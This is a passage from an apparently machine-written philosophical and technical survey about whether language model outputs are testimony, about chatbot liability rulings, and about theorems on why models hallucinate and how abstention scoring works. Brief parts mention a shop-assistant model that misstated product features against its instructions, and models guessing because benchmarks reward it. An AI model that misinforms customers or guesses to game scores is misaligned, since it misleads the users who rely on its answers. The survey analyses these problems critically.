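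Sparrow and Flenady defend the third step by arguing that responsibility makes sense only for beings that could feel remorse and suffer punishment, and that we couldn't recognise either in something without an expressive face and body. They add that the argument works equally well with any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents.

Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion is closer to the milder version than to the ungroundedness thesis, though it sounds like the latter. They discuss Brandom's example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot describes nothing, yet Brandom allows that we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably occur together. Sparrow and Flenady likewise allow that a person may observe a machine's outputs over time, conclude that they track some phenomenon, and form beliefs on that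 basis. They insist only that the person is responsible for doing so.

They still see an important difference between the parrot and a human observer. If a person says that something is red, we can use the statement itself as a premise and infer, for example, that the thing isn't green. The parrot gives us only the fact that its squawk correlates with red things. But this difference matters less once you have justifiably inferred from the squawk that the thing is red, because you can then reason from that belief to everything that follows from it. Similarly, if the woman has good reason to think that a model's "yes" correlates with real interactions, she can conclude that she shouldn't take the two medicines together without advice.

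On Sparrow and Flenady's account, people rarely notice the testimony gap because another person has usually vouched for the machine already. A suitable person can bring a machine's outputs into the practice of giving and asking for reasons by accepting responsibility for them. This person must have a record of sound judgment and some way to tell whether the machine is working properly, but doesn't always need to know how to explain its workings. Having observed over a long time that it is reliable may be enough. If someone challenges the output, "the machine said so" may excuse the person who vouched for it, but it doesn't justify the claim. To do that, they would have to give reasons for thinking the machine reliable.

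Sparrow and Flenady also warn that communities may hold people responsible for outputs they could not check. For instance, a hospital might require a doctor to sign off on hundreds of a model's recommendations a day. The signature would look like an assurance from someone who had assessed the recommendations, although no one had.

### Reputation and the thinking behind a text

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), a post by TsviBT on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar case about the people who share a model's text. One of its arguments is that when people assert things publicly, others can track how often they are right and on which subjects, question them, and trace their claims back to a source. Suppose David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David has only one witness. Likewise, two colleagues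 who repeat a model's answer without mentioning the model can look like independent sources.

The post also argues that readers care about the thinking that produced a text. They want to know how the writer reached a view, what they considered and rejected, and how the view will develop. It claims that a model's text has no such thinking behind it, so someone who publishes that text as their own leaves readers "interacting with nothing".

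Several commenters disagreed. One argued that some texts depend on their author more than others. A 2,000-digit number that refuted a famous mathematical conjecture, and that anyone could easily check, would be just as valuable if a model had produced it, while a collection of Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses would lose all its value if a model had made it up. Another commenter observed that nearly the same complaint applies to people who hire a human ghostwriter, so it doesn't depend on any theory about models. Others rejected the post's claim that models don't investigate, arguing that models look things up and correct their own work. TsviBT replied that the claim was about investigation that creates new concepts.

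The ghostwriter comparison shows what is most convincing in the post. People who present a model's text as their own invite trust in their knowledge and judgment, and readers may be misled about both. The woman's case is different because she knows she is reading a model's output. TsviBT says the objection to sharing such text would remain even if models had minds, because the text would still not be the testimony of the person who shared it.

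The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), gives a related argument that appeals only to evidence. A text's view is more likely to be worth thinking about if an expert wrote the text than if a model generated it, so authorship matters before anyone has assessed the argument itself. On this argument, the difference is one of degree. If a model's proposals in some field turned out to deserve attention as often as an expert's, the fact that a model generated a text would be equally good evidence.

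### Can a company assert through its model?

If a model can't vouch for its outputs, perhaps the company behind it does. Nickel's example of how this could work is a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's, and he is responsible for it. Green and Michel discuss a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses every fine the system issues.

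Williams and Bayne think this works badly for general chatbots. The father knows what he wants his daughter to say, but nobody at the company has considered the woman's question about her medicines. They also report a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. A spokesperson who reads from a script only passes on someone else's assertion, but a model that composes new answers seems to do more. A spokesperson who is free to interpret makes their own assertions about what the employer believes, but a model in that role would need the abilities that critics say it lacks.

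Löhr argues that treating owners as the speakers leaves a "speech act responsibility gap". He imagines a household assistant that announces that a film starts at 8 pm. The user, who is in Amsterdam, complains that this was the time in Hong Kong, and the assistant produces a promise to be more careful. It is unclear who now owes the user more care, since the company made no such promise and the assistant doesn't seem able to owe anybody anything. Löhr concludes that we must either deny that chatbots speak or broaden our concept of responsibility to cover them, and he prefers to broaden it. But the way users talk to a device is weak evidence that it can have obligations, since people also complain to ticket machines.

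Courts have had to decide who is responsible for a chatbot's false statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had used a chatbot on the airline's website after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Its reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept such requests after travel. The decision doesn't establish what kind of chatbot this was, because the airline gave no information about it.

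Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, since customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

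The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. The chatbot on a cosmetic treatment company's website had described the company's two managing directors, doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a qualification neither held. The company argued that no human decision lay behind the chatbot's answers because it worked autonomously by calculating probabilities. The court replied that the company used the chatbot as a technical means of communicating with customers, which made the answers the company's own commercial conduct. The company had also shown that it could control the chatbot when it stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter after a consumer association complained.

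The court rejected the argument that customers know chatbots make mistakes and check their answers. It ordered the company to stop making the false claims, but *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) notes that the judgment was not yet final. California has gone further. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a statute enacted in 2025 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it autonomously caused the harm, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

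These rulings weaken the claim that nobody is accountable for a chatbot's output. But legal liability doesn't show that a company asserted anything. A shop can be liable for faulty scales without having asserted what each bag of apples weighs. In both cases, a business's chatbot gave false information about the business's own services. The business knew the facts, and customers could reasonably take information on its website as coming from the business. The Hamm court thought it obvious that patients would ask about the doctors' qualifications. The developer of a general chatbot, by contrast, can foresee that some of the chatbot's answers about medicines will be false, but often not which ones, and may never have claimed to vouch for each answer.

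Liability can still affect whether users' beliefs are justified. If a company must pay for false answers, it has a reason to test its chatbot, and a customer who knows this has some reason to expect accuracy. The company's liability is evidence about the chatbot, so an eavesdropper who knows of it has just as much reason to expect accuracy as the customer.

### What depends on calling it testimony

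If models never assert, tell or testify, and no company does so through them, users can't get justification from an assurance. Some philosophers think hearers have a default right to believe what others tell them unless there is reason for doubt. That right might cover only testimony, so users may not have it for a model's output. These losses would matter most to someone like Nora, who found a tablet and had almost no evidence about how well it worked, and much less to Ana, who had read tests of her medical app and checked many of its answers.

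Ana can treat the model's "yes" as evidence whether or not we call it testimony. Freiman reports that the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker describes automated station announcements as "fake testimony", but accepts that passengers don't lose their basis for believing the announcements when they discover that a machine produces them. Brandom's parrot and Mallory's make-believe can also give people a basis for belief. So even if models testify to nothing, it can still be possible to learn from them as we do from instruments, or from speakers who don't know what they say. And if models did testify, this wouldn't make their statements reliable, since careless people and liars testify too.

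The label also matters when users pass an answer on. If the woman tells her sister, who takes the same two medicines, that the medicines interact, her sister has an ordinary assurance from a person. The woman is now answerable for the claim, and if her sister asks how she knows, she needs a better reason than that a model produced it. She could say that she has checked the model's answers on medicines many times, or that she confirmed this one with a pharmacist.

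## Learning from a source that does not know

Suppose a woman reads in a language model's output that two medicines interact, and she tells her sister. Many philosophers think that people can pass on knowledge only if they have it. If these philosophers are right and the model knew nothing, both women could correctly believe that the medicines interact without knowing that they do.

### No knower, no knowledge

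One half of the transmission view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is that speakers who don't know something can't give others knowledge of it by testifying to it.

Defenders of this condition, who include Tyler Burge and Robert Audi, often compare testimony with memory. You can't remember that the bakery is closed if you never knew it, and they think you likewise can't learn it from a friend who doesn't know it. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, compare trying to learn from such a friend to relying on someone as broke as you are to pay your bar tab.

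The condition yields a short argument about models:

1. A hearer knows something by testimony only if the speaker knows it.
2. A language model knows nothing.
3. Therefore nobody gets testimonial knowledge from a language model.

Even if the second premise is true, the conclusion is weaker than the ungroundedness thesis because it concerns knowledge rather than justification. Audi holds that testimony can only transmit knowledge, not create it, but that it can create justification. The argument also applies only to testimony, so critics who say that models don't testify can't use it.

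### Lackey's three speakers

Jennifer Lackey rejects the first premise. Her best-known counterexample, which Carter and Nickel quote in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*, is about Stella, a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade and believes in creationism. Stella admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her belief, which rests on faith. She doesn't want to impose that faith on her pupils, and she thinks a teacher should present what the evidence best supports. She therefore consults reliable books and tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella doesn't know this, because she doesn't believe it, but her pupils seem to learn it from her.

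Lackey's second speaker, Persia, believes what she says but isn't justified. Like the patient with the eye drops, she was warned by a doctor not to trust her sight, and the warning defeats her justification even though her eyes work perfectly. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park, and later tells a friend about it. The friend has never heard of the warning and has good reason to trust Persia, so Lackey concludes that the friend knows about the badger.

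This case is less convincing than Stella's. Gilbert Harman described a woman who reads a true newspaper report of an assassination, unaware that everyone else has heard a false denial on television. Harman thought the denial kept her from knowing about the assassination, but William Lycan thought she did know. Anyone who agrees with Harman could say that the doctor's warning likewise keeps Persia's friend from knowing.

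The third speaker, Bertha, has two brain lesions. One makes her consistently mistake one animal for another, so that when she sees a deer she believes it is a horse. The other makes her consistently misreport the animals she believes she has seen, so that when she believes she has seen a horse she says it was a deer. Her beliefs about animals are mostly false and she rarely says what she believes, but the two faults cancel out, so her statements are nearly always true. She tells a neighbour, who has found her reliable for years, that there is a deer on the trail. Lackey argues that the neighbour then knows there is a deer there.

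Bertha's case is far-fetched, but it illustrates how a source can give accurate reports despite faulty internal states, which can also happen in a model. If a surgeon repaired only her eyesight, nearly all her reports about deer would become false. Similarly, a developer who removed one of two offsetting faults could make a model's answers worse, and its earlier record would then mislead users.

Lackey concludes from cases like these that hearers learn from a speaker's words. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words* contrasts this "statement view" with the more common "belief view", which holds that words only express a private belief and the hearer learns from that belief. Zimmerman (2008), reviewing Lackey's book *Learning from Words*, explains that what matters for Lackey is whether someone is reliable as a speaker, which is different from being reliable as a believer.

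The speaker's knowing something is also not enough for the hearer to learn it from her. In another of Lackey's cases, Jill has seen an orca and says so, but she would have said so anyway to promote a whale-watching business. Her hearer's belief is true only by luck. The tuned shop assistant in the experiment by Liang and colleagues was similar. It usually answered that an item had the feature a customer wanted, even when its instructions said otherwise. Even if that model knew the facts, customers would not have learned them from its answers.

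### Which speaker is a model most like?

A model that copies a passage from a document resembles Ian, an eight-year-old in an example from Carter and Nickel. Ian's father has laryngitis, so Ian phones the internet provider and repeats its instructions for fixing the router without understanding them. His father then fixes it. Defenders of the transmission view can say that the knowledge came from the call centre and that Ian acted like a voice message machine.

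A model that explains human evolution in its own words is more like Stella. It draws on many texts, rephrases them and can respond to further questions, whether or not it believes what it says. But Stella understands the evidence and chooses good books because she thinks she owes it to her pupils. A model's accuracy depends instead on the choice of training text and the rewards in post-training, and on some topics these produce unreliable answers.

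Audi's objection to Stella's case also applies to models. If the pupils rely only on Stella, they don't know, because she would teach whatever the school required, true or false. If they also rely on the school to require only truths, they may know, but not by testimony alone. Carter and Nickel reply that the second half of this objection would rule out almost everything people learn in classrooms. The first half is harder to dismiss. There is a serious objection to relying on a model's answer if the model would have given it even had it been false, because raters liked it.

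Paul Faulkner accepts that the pupils learn from Stella but thinks the case refutes only a poor formulation of the transmission view. On his account, biologists knew about *Homo erectus*, and their knowledge reached the pupils through Stella even though she lacked it herself. This weaker version of the view requires that someone earlier in the chain knew, but not that the speaker did. The woman's belief about her medicines can meet this requirement, since doctors discovered the interaction and wrote about it.

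Stella relays textbook claims that other people know to be true, whereas a model may compose a sentence that nobody has written. Suppose a model has learned from its training text which enzymes break down which drugs. It correctly outputs that two rare drugs interact, though nobody has ever studied them together. No one earlier in the chain knew this, so Faulkner's version implies that a user can't learn it from the model by testimony.

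Peter Graham devised a human case with this feature. Mr Jones, another creationist who teaches evolution, finds a fossil on a school trip. He works out what the theory implies and tells the children that the extinct creature lived there millions of years ago. He doesn't believe this, so the children are the first to know it, if anyone is. Because Jones is not a practising scientist, Carter and Nickel propose a stricter case. A physicist observes a particle whose existence conflicts with a religious doctrine. Two other physicists repeat the experiment and recommend the paper for publication, and Stella teaches the result. All four hold the doctrine, so none of them believes the particle exists, but Stella's students seem to learn that it does.

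Burge replies that the chain as a whole can have knowledge that no single member has, as often happens with long proofs. Carter and Nickel worry that this is dogmatic unless there is some independent reason to think that knowledge must be somewhere in the chain. The example of the two rare drugs makes this worry more pressing, because chemists knew which enzymes each drug affects but nobody had put the facts together. If knowing scattered facts counts as collectively knowing everything that follows from them, the transmission view excludes very little.

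Horvath (2008), in *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety*, suggests a different condition: someone in the chain must have had access to a reliable source other than testimony, even if that person didn't believe what it showed. In Horvath's example, René thinks that an evil demon creates all his experiences. He sees a football match over a wall and accurately describes it to his friend John, who is too short to see it. René believes none of what he describes, but his eyesight is excellent, so John learns what is happening.

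Horvath argues that even this condition has an exception. In the example, a unique cosmic event makes Peter, a perfect informant, say aloud that audible sound waves occur. Peter has no source for the claim, but saying it makes it true, so his friend's belief could not easily have been false. Few statements make themselves true, and Horvath grants that the exception hardly affects ordinary testimony. The condition is therefore a good guide to most outputs. For example, a model trained only on medical articles can draw on observations when it reports a well-known drug interaction, but it has no source for its guess at Sally Hemings's year of birth.

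### Counter-closure

Baggio's *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems* treats the transmission view as one of a family of principles. A closure principle says, roughly, that people know whatever they competently deduce from what they know. A counter-closure principle says that if someone knows a conclusion, and believes it only because they inferred it from a certain premise, they must know the premise. Replacing the premise with a speaker gives the transmission view. Another principle says that nobody can come to understand something solely through a speaker who doesn't understand it.

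Together these principles seem to stop models from being a source of knowledge or understanding. Baggio argues that they are false, beginning with inference. In an example from Ted Warfield, a man reads 2:58 on his watch and concludes that he isn't late for a meeting at seven. His premise is false because it is 2:57, but he knows the conclusion. According to Baggio, this is because he could easily fall back on a nearby truth, that it is about 2:58. By contrast, someone who falsely believes that their classmate Nogot owns a Ford might infer that a classmate owns one. The conclusion is true because a different classmate does, but the person has no reason to believe it apart from the false belief about Nogot, and so doesn't know it.

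The same distinction applies to a model's small errors. Suppose a model's answer gives May 1931 as the opening date of a bridge that opened in June 1931, and a user infers that the bridge was open by 1939. If the model's dates are rarely off by more than a few months, the user may well know this. If the date comes from a confusion with another bridge, the user doesn't know it, even though it is true.

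Baggio argues about testimony by analogy from three cases. The first is Stella's. In the second, which comes from Federica Malfatti, Lilith denies that humans cause climate change but teaches the scientific consensus accurately. The third is HealthBot-X, an invented medical system that has no beliefs. In each case, the source lacks the relevant belief but draws on reliable material, and hearers with reason to trust it accept what it says. Swapping the sources would make no difference to the hearers, provided each handled the material equally well. Baggio concludes that if Stella's pupils can learn from her, people can learn from HealthBot-X.

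The analogy is good, but the medical story is a weak illustration of it. Tom has had unexplained pain and weakness for more than five years. HealthBot-X suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare disorder, and recommends an antibody test. His doctors then confirm the diagnosis. Baggio answers that the system prompted the test and had already given the doctors a basic understanding of Tom's condition. But before the result came back, they arguably had only a hypothesis worth testing. The system's suggestion was useful, as a medical student's might have been, but that doesn't show that the doctors knew the diagnosis from its output alone.

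Baggio gives a better example in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Scientists knew the physical principles that govern protein folding but couldn't in practice work out many of the structures from them, so AlphaFold's predictions did more than relay what somebody knew. Their value doesn't depend on a speaker's knowledge, and researchers can judge them by how well earlier predictions matched structures found by experiment.

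One might object that language models don't testify, because nobody can hold them responsible. Baggio replies that we can assess a heart by whether it pumps blood reliably, though a heart follows no rules, and that we can assess a medical system's statements in a similar way. This shows that standards can apply to a system that doesn't accept them. It doesn't show that a system that meets them is testifying, since a thermometer can also work well or badly, and thermometers don't testify. But Baggio's main conclusion doesn't depend on calling the models' output testimony if people can learn from models as they learn from instruments.

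### A dial and a sentence

A thermometer knows nothing, but people learn the temperature from it because the temperature causes the reading. Carter and Nickel point out that scientific instruments that report in natural language can also give their users knowledge, and that we don't have to suppose the instruments know anything.

In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2023) argues that beliefs from conversational systems need their own category, technology-based beliefs. An instrument-based belief comes from a non-human source that gives a sign, such as the position of a needle. A testimony-based belief comes from a person's statement in natural language. A technology-based belief comes from a non-human source that produces a statement in natural language, so anyone assessing it can examine both how the machine works and the content of the statement.

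Freiman complains that existing theories of instruments assess the device and the user's senses but neglect content. When a charger shows a green light, for instance, they cover the reliability of the light and the user's eyes, but not the proposition that the battery is full. This complaint seems overstated, because a reliable light is one that shows green when the battery is full. Freiman argues more convincingly that a fuel gauge has a simple physical connection with the fuel in the tank, whereas software, algorithms and data from many people help to produce a language model's sentence.

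A dial also measures one quantity, so tests of some readings are good evidence about others. A model can produce sentences about anything, and what it says may depend closely on the facts for one topic and not at all for the next. Graham and Bachman describe Goldman's example of a box that contains many broken thermometers, all stuck at 98°F, and one that works. Someone happens to pick the working one, and it reads 98°F. Goldman denies that this person learns their temperature, because they could easily have picked a broken one. A model can be like a box of thermometers with a single display, where the topic of the question determines which thermometer's reading appears. The user needs some way to tell which topics the model is reliable on.

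The category "technology-based belief" identifies what an assessment should examine, but it sets no standard for deciding when such a belief is knowledge. It covers both a recorded station announcement and a model's answer, though they work in completely different ways, and it includes true and invented answers alike.

### When no human knows

The theories disagree most about the two rare drugs. Suppose that the model knows nothing, but its answers about both common and rare drugs are highly reliable. Most of the theories give only necessary conditions, so "possible" in this table means that the theory doesn't rule out knowledge.

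| View | An interaction that doctors know about | A real interaction that nobody knows about |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker must know | No testimonial knowledge | No testimonial knowledge |
| Someone earlier in the chain must know (Faulkner) | Possible | No testimonial knowledge |
| The chain must know collectively (Burge) | Possible | Possible, if scattered facts are enough |
| Someone in the chain must have a reliable source other than testimony (Horvath) | Possible | Possible, if research on each drug counts as a source about the pair |
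| The words must be reliable (Lackey's view, extended to models) | Possible | Possible |
| The output must be a reliable sign of the facts (instruments) | Possible, but not by testimony | Possible, but not by testimony |

Lackey wouldn't extend her conclusion to language models, since she limits testimony to persons, but her three cases don't depend on that limit. Even the strictest version of the transmission view rules out only one way to gain knowledge. Its defenders accept that people learn from thermometers, so they need a further argument to show that nobody can learn from a model in the same way.

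If no such argument succeeds, a user could be the first person to know that the two rare drugs interact. That user would need good evidence that the model is reliable about pairs nobody has studied. Its accuracy on well-known pairs is weak evidence of this, because it may have learned those answers directly from its training text. A better test would compare the model's answers with research on pairs that were first studied after its training ended. The transmission view doesn't apply to a mathematician who follows every step of a model's new proof, because the mathematician's belief then rests on the proof and not on trust in the model.

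## Mathematical results on why models state falsehoods

People can rely on a language model more sensibly if they know when it fails. Several theorems show that models trained to predict text will output some falsehoods even if all their training text is true. The theorems also show which kinds of fact models are most likely to get wrong.

### Why good prediction leads to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, start from the difference between predicting text and stating facts. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, because people often write such sentences. But a program that makes up new sentences of this kind will nearly always produce false ones, because there are far more possible lunches than lunches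 that people ate.

Facts like this are arbitrary, meaning that nobody can work them out from a rule or from other facts. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to get these systematic facts wrong.

Their theorem applies calibration to the statements a model generates. Roughly, a model is calibrated in their sense if the statements to which it assigns a given probability have that same probability, on average, in the kind of text it learned from.

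How often a calibrated model errs depends on how many facts its training text left out, which Alan Turing found a way to estimate. Suppose the text contains a million reports of lunches, and half of them describe a lunch that no other report mentions. If you remove one report at random, there is a 50% chance that the rest don't contain that fact. The next new report therefore also has about a 50% chance of describing a lunch that the text doesn't contain. A calibrated model gives about half its probability to lunches it has never encountered, and almost all of these are false. With at least 99% probability, the simplest version of the bound is:

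H ≥ M − C − 300F/W − 7/√n

H is the rate of false statements, M is the share of training statements that report a fact found only once, and C is the model's miscalibration. F is the number of true statements the model could make, W is the number of false statements it could make, and n is the number of training statements. In the lunch example, W is vastly larger than F and the last term is 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model makes false statements at least 49% of the time.

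### From generating answers to classifying them

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended this result to models that respond to prompts and can output "I don't know". Their proof turns a question about generating text into one about classifying it. The proof also appears in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

Imagine a quiz in which half the items are true statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The task is to label each one valid or invalid. Any model can take this quiz if we label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible falsehoods. The theorem is:

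err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates a falsehood.
- err_iiv is the share of quiz items that this method labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of possible valid statements.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements labelled valid and their total probability in the source of the training text.

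The factor of 2 arises because falsehoods make up half the quiz, so each falsehood has probability 1/(2|E|) there. If the method labels a falsehood valid, the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. That falsehood therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The method can also label true statements invalid. Suppose these mislabelled statements make up 30% of the source text, and so 15% of the quiz. A calibrated model then gives 30% of its probability to statements labelled invalid. Each of them gets at most 1/|E|, so the true ones get at most |V|/|E| in total, and the rest of the 30% goes to falsehoods.

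For example, suppose the birthdays of 100 people are missing from a model's training text. Ignoring leap years and abstention, there are 100 true claims about their birthdays and 36,400 false ones. With no evidence favoring any date, the model gives each claim a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold. The method therefore labels every claim invalid and gets half the quiz wrong. With δ at zero, the model must err at least 2 × 0.5 − 100/36,400 of the time, or 99.7%. This matches the error rate of guessing dates at random, which is wrong 364 times in 365. If the model had learned all 100 birthdays, it could give each true claim a probability of 1/100 and make no errors.

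### Birthdays that appear only once

A second theorem applies this to arbitrary facts in general. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and that "I don't know" is never an error. With at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by N.

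Suppose the text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements are the only mention of that person's birthday, so the singleton rate is 20%. The second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 20%. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the minimum error rate falls to about 8%.

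The model could memorise all 20 million of those birthdays without contradicting the theorem. Their number matters because we can use it to estimate how many other birthdays the text left out. The 20% is an average over questions asked as often as their topics come up in the text, but a model that has to give a date is almost always wrong about someone whose birthday it never encountered and almost never wrong about Einstein's.

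Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple models that predict each word from the one before it, trained on facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows this gap between the two shares because miscalibration also rose.

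### How a model can escape the bounds

These results apply to models that have only been pretrained. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions. Post-training optimizes for other things and can increase δ. For example, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

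Making a model less calibrated can reduce its false statements. Miao and Kearns did this by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which reduced false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy.

A model can also avoid errors by abstaining. The theorem is consistent with an error-free model that always outputs "I don't know", because δ is close to 1 for that model if the answer is rare in its training text. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful error-free system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise abstains. They conclude that hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods, are inevitable only for models that have had no post-training.

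*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable for every model. One of its proofs lists all models and all questions. It then defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, does the same for the second question and the second model, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. But this proof defines the correct answers so that the models are wrong, whereas whether two medicines interact doesn't depend on what any model outputs. The proof also gives no error rate, so it is consistent with a model being wrong only once in a trillion questions.

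Another of their proofs uses the halting problem. No algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. But the proof assumes that the model always answers yes or no, so it doesn't apply to a model that can abstain.

### True statements that nobody has made before

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, any model that outputs statements that are not in its training text will very probably output falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. More training text alone does not prevent this as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

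This result depends on two strong assumptions, so it is weaker evidence than it seems against learning something new from a model. The first is that a statement counts as a fact only if it could have come from the source of the training text. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence that would never appear there counts as a falsehood. The second is that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for the birthdays of strangers, but not for claims about how two rare drugs interact when the text describes which enzymes each one affects.

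Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, show that hardly any discovery is possible under these assumptions, whatever the learning method. They instead suppose that the training text makes some new statements more plausible than others, without settling whether they are true. If each of these more plausible statements has a probability between α and β of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods among them is between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If the probabilities are between 0.1 and 0.8, for example, that ratio could be anywhere from one discovery per nine falsehoods to four discoveries per falsehood.

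They also trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and checked the proposals against results that appeared after the models' original training. Models made more discoveries when their training data contained more facts that appeared only once. The statistic that predicts errors about birthdays can therefore also predict discoveries in subjects where known facts are evidence about unknown ones.

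### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach models to abstain when they are likely to be wrong, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the most popular tests discourage this. Nine of the ten they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, abstaining scores 0, while an answer with probability p of being right scores p on average. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever it has any chance of being right, even a 1 in 365 chance of naming the right birthday.

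In a comparison of two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. Subtracting a point for each error would reverse the ranking.

These tests certainly reward guessing, but it is less certain that this explains why models still guess, because that depends on how much developers select for test scores. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* that ten fairly small models had internal signals that distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions, yet leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. This fits the explanation, since the models had useful information that they didn't fully use, but the experiment didn't test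 whether scoring was the cause.

### A scoring rule that makes abstention worthwhile

The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A developer chooses a threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

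Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So answering is better exactly when p is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. If the answer is only 70% likely to be right, the expected score is −0.2, and the model should abstain. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The expected score is then −1 for an answer that is 80% likely to be right and 0.5 for one that is 95% likely to be right. If the model's "yes" to the woman with two medicines is 90% likely to be right, its expected score is 0.6 at the first threshold and 0 at the second, the same as abstaining.

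The right threshold, t, depends on how bad an error would be. OpenAI's published rules rank right answers above abstention and abstention above wrong answers, but this ranking doesn't determine t.

In *Answer or Abstain*, Jiang (2026) proves how much abstention can help a system that learns to answer yes-or-no questions. It can't help at thresholds (t) up to 0.5. At t = 0.75 it can at most halve the shortfall from a perfect score, and at t = 0.9 it can reduce it to a fifth at best. The reason is clearest for a fact that the system has never encountered and can't infer. Abstaining falls short of a perfect score by 1 point at both thresholds, because the question remains unanswered. A coin-flip guess falls short by an average of 2 points at t = 0.75 and 5 points at t = 0.9.

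The rule also works only if a model can estimate its chance of being right and acts on the estimate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent rule, notes that an incentive doesn't give a model knowledge of that chance. When Kalai and colleagues stated the rule to four leading models in February 2026, the models abstained more at higher thresholds. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

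Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Because the wording mattered far more than t, frequent abstention doesn't show that a model's decision to abstain is based on its chance of being right. Stating the rule in a prompt may therefore not be enough, though these results don't refute it as a way of scoring or training models.

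### Which answers the theorems cast doubt on

The theorems show that a single process, text prediction, can have an error rate close to 100% for one kind of question and close to zero for another. The rate depends on how often the training text states a fact and whether a pattern connects that fact to others. Jack Lyons's version of reliabilism uses variables of this kind to divide processes into types. The theorems count against the ungroundedness thesis, which treats all outputs alike because the same process produces them. They count equally against trusting a model on every subject because it does well on some.

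| Question | Do the theorems predict errors after pretraining? |
|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | No, because the training text repeats the answer many times |
| What is 347 + 586? | No, because a rule determines the answer |
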